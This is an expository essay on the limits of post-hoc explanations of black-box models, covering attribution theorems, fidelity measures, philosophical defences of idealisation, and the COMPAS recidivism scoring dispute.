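Their theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. They are linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

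Attributions that satisfy completeness can fail to show how a model's prediction changes with a feature. Suppose that a model uses only age and that its average predicted risk is 59%. If it also predicts a 59% risk for a 25-year-old, completeness requires his attribution for age to be zero, whether the predicted risk is the same at every age near 25 or drops sharply with each birthday.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result about complete and linear attributions. They considered a user who sees a feature's attribution and must decide, say, whether the model's output rises or falls with that feature. They added the user's probability of being right about the least favourable rising model to the probability of being right about the least favourable falling model. Random guessing gives a total of 1. If the model comes from a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks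 of reasonable size, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

The proof concerns the worst case, so a method could still be right about most models and fail badly on only a few. But Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard data sets of tables and images and found that the methods could fail on average too. They point to a clinical-trials study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which nobody can safely conclude from a Shapley value alone.

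The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it is not evidence against using plain gradients for questions about a tiny change. Users can instead change the feature, run the model again and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this many times and report that it can outperform more elaborate attribution methods when the question is precise. As with the invented ensemble, this requires access to the model.

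*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for attributions to groups of features. Model A illustrates why groups might help, since an explanation that gave the whole output of 1 to the pair would show the reader that neither feature does anything alone.

### When is a local explanation informative?

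Bilodeau and colleagues left room for gradients and for other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cover more of them. They ask how much a person learns about a model from the explanation of one case, beyond what she already knew from the prediction. Their definition compares two sets of functions:

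- F(predict) contains every function that the model could be, given what she knows about its type and its prediction for this case.
- F(explain) contains the members of F(predict) that would also have produced this explanation.

The explanation is informative if F(explain) is less complex than F(predict). Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit randomly assigned labels (the Rademacher complexity). If the explanation doesn't reduce this complexity, the model could still do practically anything elsewhere. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is uninformative by this definition because it excludes no functions, even though it is perfectly faithful.

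For example, if a person knows that a model is linear, its prediction and gradient for a single case reveal the whole model. But if the model may also have tiny, steep ripples, its gradient at one point could come entirely from a ripple. The proof takes any function that gives the right prediction for the case and bends it in a small region around the case until its gradient there matches the explanation. The region can be so narrow that the outputs for everyone else in a sample stay the same, so the gradient doesn't narrow down how the model treats those people.

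Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods, including anchors, which are rules describing a region where the model gives most cases the same label:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with small gradients and little curvature |
| Counterfactual | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose output can change only at a limited rate |
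| SHAP | Decision trees in general | Shallow decision trees |
| Anchor | Decision trees in general | Shallow decision trees |

The result by Günther and colleagues comes closest, of those discussed here, to counting against post-hoc explanation as a whole. Adebayo and colleagues found failures in particular saliency methods, and the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about complete and linear attributions. Günther and colleagues suspect that any method that explains one case at a time will fail on complex functions, but they have proved this only for specific methods. Their proofs do not cover surrogates that imitate a model across all cases.

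Günther and colleagues' standard is also demanding, because it measures what someone learns about how the model treats other cases. A borrower who is told that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt learns something true and useful about her own application, even if the explanation counts as uninformative by that standard. Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from such explanations unless the developer supplies further assurances. This is too strong for the borrower, but much more reasonable for an auditor who wants to infer from a few explained refusals how the lender treats everyone else. Günther and colleagues also cite several studies which found that the people who supply explanations can manipulate them, which gives the auditor another reason for caution.

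A developer could make explanations informative by guaranteeing that the model's output never changes faster than a stated rate, or by certifying that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. Neither would require a model that people can read. A neural network's output might change smoothly enough for its gradients to be informative, even though the network has millions of weights and is still a black box in Rudin's sense. For SHAP, the table is more favourable to Rudin, because people could simply read a shallow decision tree.

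### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

A proof about a class of functions does not reveal how much of a particular model an explanation conveys. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed a way to measure this. They use the explanation to rebuild the model's predictions and then check how close the rebuilt predictions are on cases that played no part in the explanation:

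Q(E) = R²(g, f) = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average f)²

E is the explanation, f is the black box, and g is the predictor built from E. Q measures fidelity for numerical outputs. It is 1 if g's predictions match f's perfectly, 0 if they are no better than always giving f's average output, and negative if they are worse than that.

Selbæk and Hammer build g by turning each explanation into one curve per feature and adding up the curves. They compare four methods. Partial dependence plots (PDPs) are already curves, showing, for example, the average prediction if everyone in the data had a certain age. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are similar but add up small changes in the prediction between neighbouring feature values, which avoids most of the improbable combinations. SHAP and LIME produce numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer average those numbers over cases with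 similar feature values. They don't adjust the curves to improve the match, because a flexible second model could make up for a poor explanation.

The study used 13 real data sets, on subjects such as diabetes, wine quality and the strength of concrete, and 9 synthetic designs. The black boxes were of four types: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. These are the average scores on the real data:

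| Method | Q with the original curves | Q after rescaling the curves | Q after shuffling the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

To check the measure, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, which destroys the explanation but keeps the sizes of the effects. The last column gives the resulting scores, which are all below zero.

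SHAP did best on real data, beating PDP on 12 of the 13 sets. The order depended on whether the features were related to each other, as they nearly always are in real records. On five synthetic designs with independent features, PDP beat SHAP every time, though only by about 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer had proved that adding up PDP curves gives the best possible additive summary when features are independent. LIME came last, but much of its deficit came from the scale of its curves. Its score rose to 0.762 when they allowed each curve to be stretched or shrunk.

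These results are better than the theorems might lead one to expect, and there is no contradiction. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what an attribution can guarantee about a change to one case, while Selbæk and Hammer measured how well curves based on many cases reproduce ordinary predictions. A score of 0.8 still leaves a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs unaccounted for, and a defendant has no way of knowing how far off the explanation is in his own case. (Whether such a gap makes an explanation false is a separate question.)

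Even the best additive summary can score low, because curves that are added up cannot represent features that matter only in combination. If all four rows of the two-feature table are equally common, the best additive summary scores 0.67 for model A and 1 for model B. The score therefore shows a difference between the models that their attributions did not, but it doesn't show that model A requires both features.

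The averages may also make the explanations look somewhat better than they are, because Selbæk and Hammer left out one further data set on which the PDP curves for a single model were so far off that they dominated every average. They also found that LIME's standard software stores two versions of its coefficients for numerical predictions, with opposite signs, and that the obvious choice reverses every effect. They caught the mistake during development, but a less careful user might report that a feature lowers the risk when it raises it.

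Selbæk and Hammer then tested the measures that other researchers use to judge explanations. They deliberately damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, and recorded how often each measure rated the intact version as better, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Measure | Preferred the intact explanation, average of all tests | Preferred it to the shuffled one |
|---|---|---|
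| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's Q | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Infidelity worked well when the noise was heavy, but it usually gave a shuffled explanation a better score than an intact one. Selbæk and Hammer think it mostly reflects the size of the effects, which shuffling doesn't change. Sparseness and complexity measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise tends to increase that concentration by exaggerating a random feature, so both measures gave the damaged explanation the better score about two times in three.

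Q did no better than faithfulness correlation, even though the test may have favoured it slightly, because Selbæk and Hammer damaged the same kind of curves that Q uses. The other measures' failures don't count against any explanation method, but they undermine claims that a method is accurate because it scored well on sparseness or complexity, since a good score on those measures means only that the explanations are short.

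## Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Better programs might fix many of the faults described so far, but Rudin thinks that one fault will always remain. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, and she reasons as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would equal the black box.
2. Nobody would then need the black box, because people could use the explanation instead.
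3. If people could also understand the explanation, the original model would count as interpretable.
4. An understandable explanation of a real black box must therefore differ from it somewhere, and there it is wrong.

Rudin's second argument is about trust. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, she argues, people can't trust the explanations, so they can't trust the black box either.

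### A perfect match

Rudin shifts from fidelity to faithfulness in stating this argument, but the argument only needs the outputs to match. Suppose that a neural network with a million weights rejects every loan applicant whose income is below $30,000 and approves everyone else. Nobody could learn this by reading the weights, yet a one-line rule predicts every decision correctly, even if the network's arithmetic looks nothing like the rule. So "must be wrong" is too strong, but Rudin's practical point still holds, because the lender could replace the network with the rule.

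An understandable explanation that covers every case therefore either gets some cases wrong or makes the black box unnecessary. Fleisher (2022), who defends post-hoc explanation, agrees in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that nobody would need a black box if an interpretable model reproduced it perfectly.

The argument does not apply to models that are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret, since an owner could explain such a model exactly by publishing its formula.

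### True but incomplete

The claim that a perfect explanation would equal the model also assumes that an explanation gives an output for every case, as a surrogate model does. Many true statements about a model describe only part of its behavior. "Raising income never lowers this score" can be true of a model that nobody can follow, because a developer can impose that one constraint during training and leave the rest of the model just as complicated. The statement holds for every applicant, but nobody could use it to replace the model.

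Someone still has to establish that such a statement is true. If the developer did not build in the constraint, a million test cases without an exception would be good evidence but not proof. A statement about one applicant is much easier to check, because it can be tested by rerunning the model.

An explanation can therefore avoid being false by covering less, but it may then leave out what the user needs, which is another of Rudin's complaints. Räz (2024) describes the opposite problem in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. A full account of one output would include the model, its training data and how both came about, which would all be true but too much for anyone to take in. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, reports that explanations close to the model can strike users as opaque or arbitrary,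 while the explanations that users found helpful risked having little to do with what the model did.

### Wrong one time in ten

The 90% argument is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose that a lender's black box refuses everyone with an income below $30,000, and that a surrogate refuses everyone who rents their home. These are invented figures for 1,000 applicants:

| | Rents (surrogate refuses) | Owns (surrogate approves) |
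|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 (black box refuses) | 280 | 20 |
| Income of $30,000 or more (black box approves) | 80 | 620 |

The two models agree on 280 + 620 = 900 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 90%. Rudin worries that nobody can know whether a given explanation is wrong. But each applicant knows the lender's decision and can compare it with the result of the surrogate's one rule. The 20 homeowners whom the lender refused would see that the rule doesn't fit their case. The lender could also withhold the explanation from all applicants on whom the models disagree, and every remaining explanation would then agree with the black box's output.

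The 280 renters with low incomes have a worse problem. The surrogate correctly reproduces their refusals but gives the wrong reason for all of them, because the black box never considers whether anyone rents. Comparing the two models' outputs for these renters would not reveal the error. A surrogate can therefore have 90% fidelity without giving a single correct reason for a refusal. Rudin makes the same point with her example about race and recidivism, and she considers it more important than the arithmetic about the missing 10%. She is right, because checking case by case can expose mismatched outputs but miss wrong reasons in every case.

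Someone with access to the lender's model could still show that the reason is false. If they changed "rents" to "owns" for one of the 280 and ran the model again, the result would still be a refusal.

Rudin's last step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, is weaker. Accuracy on a test set is evidence about a model whether or not anyone can explain how the model works. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, point out that people may trust a system because of its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it. They also doubt that explaining a model is enough to justify the decisions people base on it. A model's good record gives a bank reason to expect few defaults, but it does not show whether the bank treated a refused applicant properly.

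### Summaries instead of explanations

Rudin thinks the word "explanation" causes much of the harm. She proposes "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead, which she regards as an easy fix. The lender in the example could truthfully report that its model refuses 78% of renters and 3% of homeowners, but telling a renter that the model refused her because she rents would add a false claim about the reason.

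Renftle and colleagues reach a similarly modest description. They imagine that Alice's email program marks a message as spam. She might ask why it did so, how the filter works, or what distinguishes spam from normal email in general. They list seven such questions and conclude that current explanation programs can be used to answer only those that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes people can interpret.

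The new wording would be more honest, but it would not suit every method. A counterfactual, for instance, describes one application, not a trend. People may also still read a summary as a reason, especially in a refusal letter. Räz says that scientists should at least label a deliberate simplification as one, and warns that later work often omits the label. Even a reader who understands the label would still not know the reason for the decision.

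### The defence from idealisation

Scientists often explain things with models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas on the assumption that its molecules don't interact. They do interact, but this makes almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure it does, and physicists use other equations. Philosophers call a deliberately false assumption like this an idealisation.

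Fleisher uses this comparison to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. Its supporters, among whom he counts Rudin, hold that post-hoc methods can't provide real understanding because an explanation model computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts that both points are true of LIME but denies that they rule out understanding, because the gas law also misdescribes how a gas works and makes some wrong predictions, yet still provides understanding.

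Fleisher names three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake. It makes the model simpler, it marks something as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value such as zero, or it suppresses some real influences so that others stand out. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model that assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher argues that LIME shows all three signs, because it fits a simple linear model, greys out the parts of a picture that don't matter, and ignores large changes to the case.

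These signs are not enough by themselves. Fleisher would judge an explanation model by the standards for any scientific model, including how well it fits the evidence and predicts new cases. He admits that current methods may often fall short, since they disagree with each other and people can manipulate them. He argues that a false explanation can in principle be useful, which could be true even if most current explanations are bad.

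The comparison is weakest where LIME sets something to zero. A physicist knows that molecules interact even though the gas law sets their interactions to zero. But a borrower who sees no number next to "income" can't tell whether the black box didn't use her income or LIME left it out.

### Sullivan's test

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that falsehood alone is no objection and asks how to tell a good idealisation from a deceptive one. Her example of a bad one is a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the simplification. Unlike the gas law, which leaves out something that hardly affects the result, the nitrogen model distorted what people wanted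 to know.

Sullivan's test asks what purpose an explanation serves, what kind of idealisation it uses and why that kind suits the purpose, whether it passes a rule that puts the standard into practice, and whether the people who receive it understand its limits. An explanation has to succeed at every stage, and the stages have to fit together. She works through the case in which an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the decision, and she considers three possible rules:

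- Map: the explanation e gives the same output as the black box b in every case, so e(x) = b(x) for all x.
- Elimination: if the explanation treats some features as irrelevant to a decision, removing any or all of them leaves the black box's decision unchanged. In symbols, b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of those features.
- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above a chosen threshold.

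The map rule brings back Rudin's argument, because an understandable explanation that satisfied the rule would make the black box unnecessary. Elimination avoids this because it concerns one decision at a time. It would also reveal the false reason in the loan example, where the surrogate treats income as irrelevant but the black box would approve the loan if the low income were replaced with a high one.

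An explanation that called every feature relevant would automatically pass the elimination rule, so the rule is only useful if explanations must also be short. As with SHAP, the result may also depend on what the tester substitutes for a removed feature. The prob rule might suit an engineer looking for faults, but Sullivan notes that users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one.

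Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are at risk of failing. Her analysis is qualitative, and she knew of no experiment that tested elimination. She infers the risk partly from studies in which researchers hid the most important feature from LIME and SHAP. As a remedy, she considers using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But nobody has a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and several at once may confuse users, so she thinks this may work only for engineers who audit models.

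### Forming a hypothesis

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends post-hoc explanations only in science, and only for models that researchers can freely inspect and run. He asks for "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the researcher states openly, and requires the researcher to test the explanation's claims against evidence. For example, if a model that diagnoses a disease relies heavily on some protein, the attribution suggests a hypothesis about the disease, which experiments can support or refute.

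Oh replies to Rudin that interpretable models are simplifications too, because they only approximate the world. This is true, but a post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about how the model produced its score. The five-line scoring system may predict a prisoner's future incorrectly, but it shows exactly how the court arrived at his score.

He also compares black boxes with human experts, who often make good decisions and then explain their reasons inaccurately. People accept these experts' judgement because the experts have a good record. The comparison supports relying on an accurate black box but gives no reason to believe the explanation that comes with it.

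Two years later, Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set a stricter limit on what scientists can conclude. They consider a model that predicts reliably and an explanation that describes the model faithfully. Scientists test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model works the way the world does. For example (the example is not theirs), a barometer can help predict storms, and an engineer can describe its mechanism perfectly, but the description does not explain how storms form.

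The gap remains even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Oh and Jin conclude that together they can at most support a candidate hypothesis, and only if the hypothesis also fits established theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested on the phenomenon itself. This is compatible with Oh's earlier defence, which already required testing, but it gives the explanation a smaller role. The explanation suggests what to investigate, and the evidence for the answer has to come from elsewhere.

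### Contesting a decision

A scientist can meet these conditions. If an attribution leads her to the wrong protein, she loses some time and money, but she will discover the mistake in her experiments, whatever the model computes. A borrower who is refused a loan has one decision to contest and usually no access to the model. The lender supplies the explanation and chooses the method, so it can pick whichever explanation looks best. Even if the lender states a limit, such as "this explanation matches 90% of our decisions", the borrower still can't tell whether it gives the right reason for hers.

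Fleisher says that if a lender tells an applicant it refused her because her low income suggested she might default, it had better be true that her income drove the decision. He believes that methods which produce real understanding will meet this standard. But his defence of idealisation allows an explanation to contain falsehoods and still produce understanding, so understanding alone can't guarantee that the stated reason is true.

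Explanations that help with one purpose can obstruct another. Sullivan distinguishes between understanding a decision, contesting it and learning how to reverse it. Advice on reversing a decision can only mention things a loan applicant can change. If the applicant's race or gender made the biggest difference, the advice will omit what she needs to contest the refusal. Sullivan would accept the omission if the lender made clear that it was giving advice and not the reason for its decision.

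The gap that Oh and Jin describe matters less to the borrower, at least at first, because she is asking about the lender's model, not about what causes people to default. A faithful explanation would answer her question, and she could get the evidence she needs for a narrow claim if a court or regulator ordered the lender to rerun the model. A few runs with a different income and a different type of housing would show which of the two mattered in her case, but not everything else that mattered. That evidence would come from the black box itself, and the explanation would only suggest what to test.

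Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainability aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified. Räz points out that a rejected loan applicant who wants to assess this may have to ask about more than her own data. She might ask why the lender used this model rather than one that would have approved her, and a counterfactual explanation cannot answer that question because it takes the model as given. If an interpretable model would have predicted just as well, Räz thinks using an inscrutable one may be sufficient grounds for challenging the decision. The lender could not answer that challenge by explaining the black box, however accurately.

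## What does the COMPAS case show?

Rudin's main real-world example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). She argues that courts don't need its secret formula, because three short rules predict new arrests equally well.

Northpointe, which now does business as Equivant, developed COMPAS in the 1990s. Courts and parole boards use its scores in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* lists it among the most widely used risk tools in the United States. The core version has one model for violent reoffending and another for reoffending of any kind. Northpointe (2011) calls COMPAS a "risk and needs assessment" because it is also meant to identify what help an offender needs.

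A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation he couldn't see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim in 2016, emphasising that the score was only advisory, and the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But the Wisconsin court required a warning in every report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning tells judges that the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret, as Rudin, Wang and Coker point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), but it doesn't help judges work out the weighting.

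### Three rules

Rudin compares COMPAS with this model, which a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

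A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts an arrest. A man of 30 with the same record fits none of the first three rules, so the model predicts no arrest. If he had two more prior offences, the model would predict an arrest.

The model's faults are just as easy to see. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. If she reaches 21 without offending again, the prediction changes to an arrest, which makes little sense. Rudin and colleagues say they don't recommend using a rule list of this kind, and that people can criticise it because they can see what it computes.

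### The Broward County comparison

The evidence on accuracy comes from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote. Of 7,214 people who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014, the study used the 6,907 with complete records. The models predicted whether each person would face a new charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, then held out each part in turn from training and tested the rule lists on it. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

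| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten parts, so the two are about equally accurate. (The lists in this test had slightly different age ranges from the one Rudin prints.) Neither is very accurate. Figures in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* show that a little under half of the 7,214 people reoffended, so always predicting that a person would not reoffend would be right slightly more than half the time.

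Dressel and Farid reached a similar result in 2018 with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. They also asked 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested the two-feature formula on the same sample, which would exaggerate its accuracy. It also took the "virtually equal predictive accuracy" as confirmation that COMPAS works well. Angelino and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing their rule lists on held-out records, but those records came from the same county and years as the rest of the data. Northpointe designed COMPAS for use in many places,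 and the rule lists might do worse outside that county.

The comparison also reduces COMPAS to a yes-or-no answer. A judge can distinguish a score of 5 from a score of 10, but the test treats them as the same prediction. The rule list has only two possible outputs, so a judge who wants to rank defendants by risk might find COMPAS more useful.

Matching COMPAS doesn't prove that a readable model can match the best black box either. Rudin writes that experts designed COMPAS from surveys and that no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it. Angelino and colleagues made a more relevant comparison and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the rule lists and several other methods, including random forests. But the random forests received only 13 yes-or-no features, based on six facts about each person. Complicated models are most useful when the data contain complicated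 patterns, and so few features leave little room for such patterns. The result supports using a simple model for this task and these data, but it provides little evidence about tasks on which some models predict far better than others.

### ProPublica and race

Angelino and colleagues took the Broward records from ProPublica, a news organisation that had used them to test COMPAS for racial bias. ProPublica (2016) found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled future criminals. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low-risk. ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher risk score for violent crime, after controlling for criminal history, later offences, age and gender.

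Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and that it had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. Northpointe also rejected the accusation, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* appeals to a different standard of fairness, predictive parity. A score has predictive parity if a high-risk label means the same chance of reoffending for every group.

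A model can meet that standard and still have very different error rates. These are invented figures for two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 60 people, of whom 36 reoffend | 30 people, of whom 18 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 40 people, of whom 12 reoffend | 70 people, of whom 21 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 24 of 52 (46%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |

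In both groups, 60% of people with a high-risk label reoffend and 30% of people with a low-risk label do. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk label. The two sides could therefore agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether the model is fair.

A model can produce this pattern without using race. Angelino and colleagues found similar differences in error rates for their rule lists, which contain no race feature. They point out that black defendants in the Broward records tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Publishing a model would not remove the differences in error rates, but it would make their source easier to find.

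### A surrogate that used race

Rudin objects to ProPublica's claim about the effect of race. To isolate that effect, ProPublica fitted a formula, called a surrogate model, to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of its features. The surrogate gave weight to race, and Rudin says ProPublica wrongly concluded that COMPAS did too. Her example of a surrogate that uses race to explain a prediction based on age and criminal history describes the same mistake.

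In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) show how this could have happened. They plotted defendants' raw scores, which COMPAS later converts to the scale of 1 to 10, against age. The lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no criminal record and the least risky answers, so the change in those scores from age to age should show how much age alone contributes. By this reconstruction, each extra year lowers the violent score by 0.205 points up to about age 22, and by 0.070 points from then until about 34.

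ProPublica's formula divided people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. According to the reconstruction, a 19-year-old would get a raw score about 0.71 points higher than an otherwise identical 24-year-old, but ProPublica's formula treated them as the same age. If the youngest people in an age group were more often black, the formula could attribute part of the effect of age to race.

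Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the prediction error by only about 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This weakens ProPublica's claim about race, but it doesn't clear COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues lacked the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the scores, and they expected those answers to be highly correlated with race. They also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores after they subtracted the effect of age. COMPAS might therefore depend heavily on questions about jobs and money, which could disadvantage poor defendants whether or not the formula uses race.

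Their reconstruction is also an attempt to explain a black box from its outputs, and they admit that they cannot verify it. They started with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives a formula that simply multiplies age by a weight. When they showed that this formula didn't fit the scores, Northpointe replied that it was only an informal description. So outsiders had drawn conclusions from a description that the company itself considered incomplete.

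The criticism does not affect ProPublica's finding about error rates. ProPublica calculated these rates by comparing the scores with what people later did, which requires no assumption about how COMPAS works.

### Typing errors

Rudin's argument about typing errors depends on the number of entries. If a clerk has a 1% chance of getting each entry wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is:

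1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of forms would then contain a mistake, though the 1% error rate is an assumption. Rudin claims only that more than half would, but she and her colleagues later wrote that the same error rate could cause multiple wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. That is an overestimate, since with 137 entries only about 40% of forms would have two or more mistakes.

Equivant disputes the number of entries. In its response to Dressel and Farid, it says that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items assess needs. A mistake in one of those items could send someone to the wrong treatment programme but could not change the risk score.

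The figure of six, by contrast, understates how much information is used, because some of the inputs are totals of several answers. The formula for the violent score in Northpointe's guide has five inputs: the person's current age, their age at first arrest, and subscales for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. The three subscales together draw on up to 26 answers, so with the two ages there are up to 28 entries that someone could get wrong.

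| What counts as an entry | Entries | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and prior offences in the rule list | 3 | 3% |
| Equivant's inputs to the risk assessment | 6 | 6% |
| Answers and ages behind the violent score | 28 | 25% |
| Rudin's count for COMPAS | 130 | 73% |

Rudin's argument still holds after this correction, but the number is much smaller. Many of those mistakes would also be harmless, because one wrong answer out of 28 may not change the score. Each entry matters more in a short model. For example, if a clerk enters two prior offences instead of one for a 22-year-old man, the three-rule list changes its prediction.

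A short, public model can also go badly wrong. The Public Safety Assessment, another risk score for courts, has nine factors and is completely transparent. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple scoring system. The court released the man before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

Publishing a model allows more people to catch such a mistake. Rudin and colleagues found a man in the Broward records with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, whose COMPAS score for violence was 1, the lowest possible. They could not tell whether this was a data-entry error, a miscalculation or the correct output of the formula. With the three-rule list, anyone who knew his age, sex and record could have checked the prediction in seconds.

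### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if it were published. This fits Northpointe's later description of it as logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. Such a model adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The five-line scoring system for released prisoners does the same with fewer inputs and rounder numbers.

COMPAS is therefore much better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Equivant could publish the formula without simplifying the model, and then defendants could recalculate their scores and researchers could see whether the formula uses race and how much weight it gives to questions about work.

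Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that this access doesn't extend to the person being scored. A defendant who suspects a mistake still depends on the agency or the company to find it.

If three rules or two features predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does, it is hard to see why a court should pay for a secret formula to do it. Equivant could answer that courts are also paying for the needs assessment, which the accuracy tests did not examine. That might justify buying the questionnaire, but it would not justify hiding how the risk score works.

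In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they called "a big change". A patent would let the company keep charging for COMPAS after disclosing how it works. Publishing COMPAS in full would also satisfy Rudin's proposed rule for regulators, without the company having to change any of the weights.

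## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

Matching COMPAS is not enough to establish Rudin's first premise, which is about the best black box that anyone could build.

Rudin calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". Because of the word "necessarily", a single problem on which an interpretable model matches every black box would prove her right, but her advice to courts and hospitals assumes that such problems are common. She makes the claim mainly for tabular data with meaningful features; images and text raise different problems. For tabular data, she says that after preprocessing there is often no significant difference between complicated models and much simpler ones. The complicated models are neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones), and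 the simpler ones are logistic regression and rule lists.

### The price of interpretability

The disagreement is easier to follow with a definition:

price of interpretability = (best accuracy of any model) − (best accuracy of any interpretable model)

If the best model of any type predicts correctly for 84% of new loan applicants and the best points table does so for 82%, using the points table lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

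The true gap in accuracy between the best model of any kind and the best interpretable model can never be negative, because the first group includes the second. A stricter definition of "interpretable" can't narrow the gap either, since removing models from a group never raises the accuracy of its best member. The dispute is therefore about whether the gap is usually close to zero.

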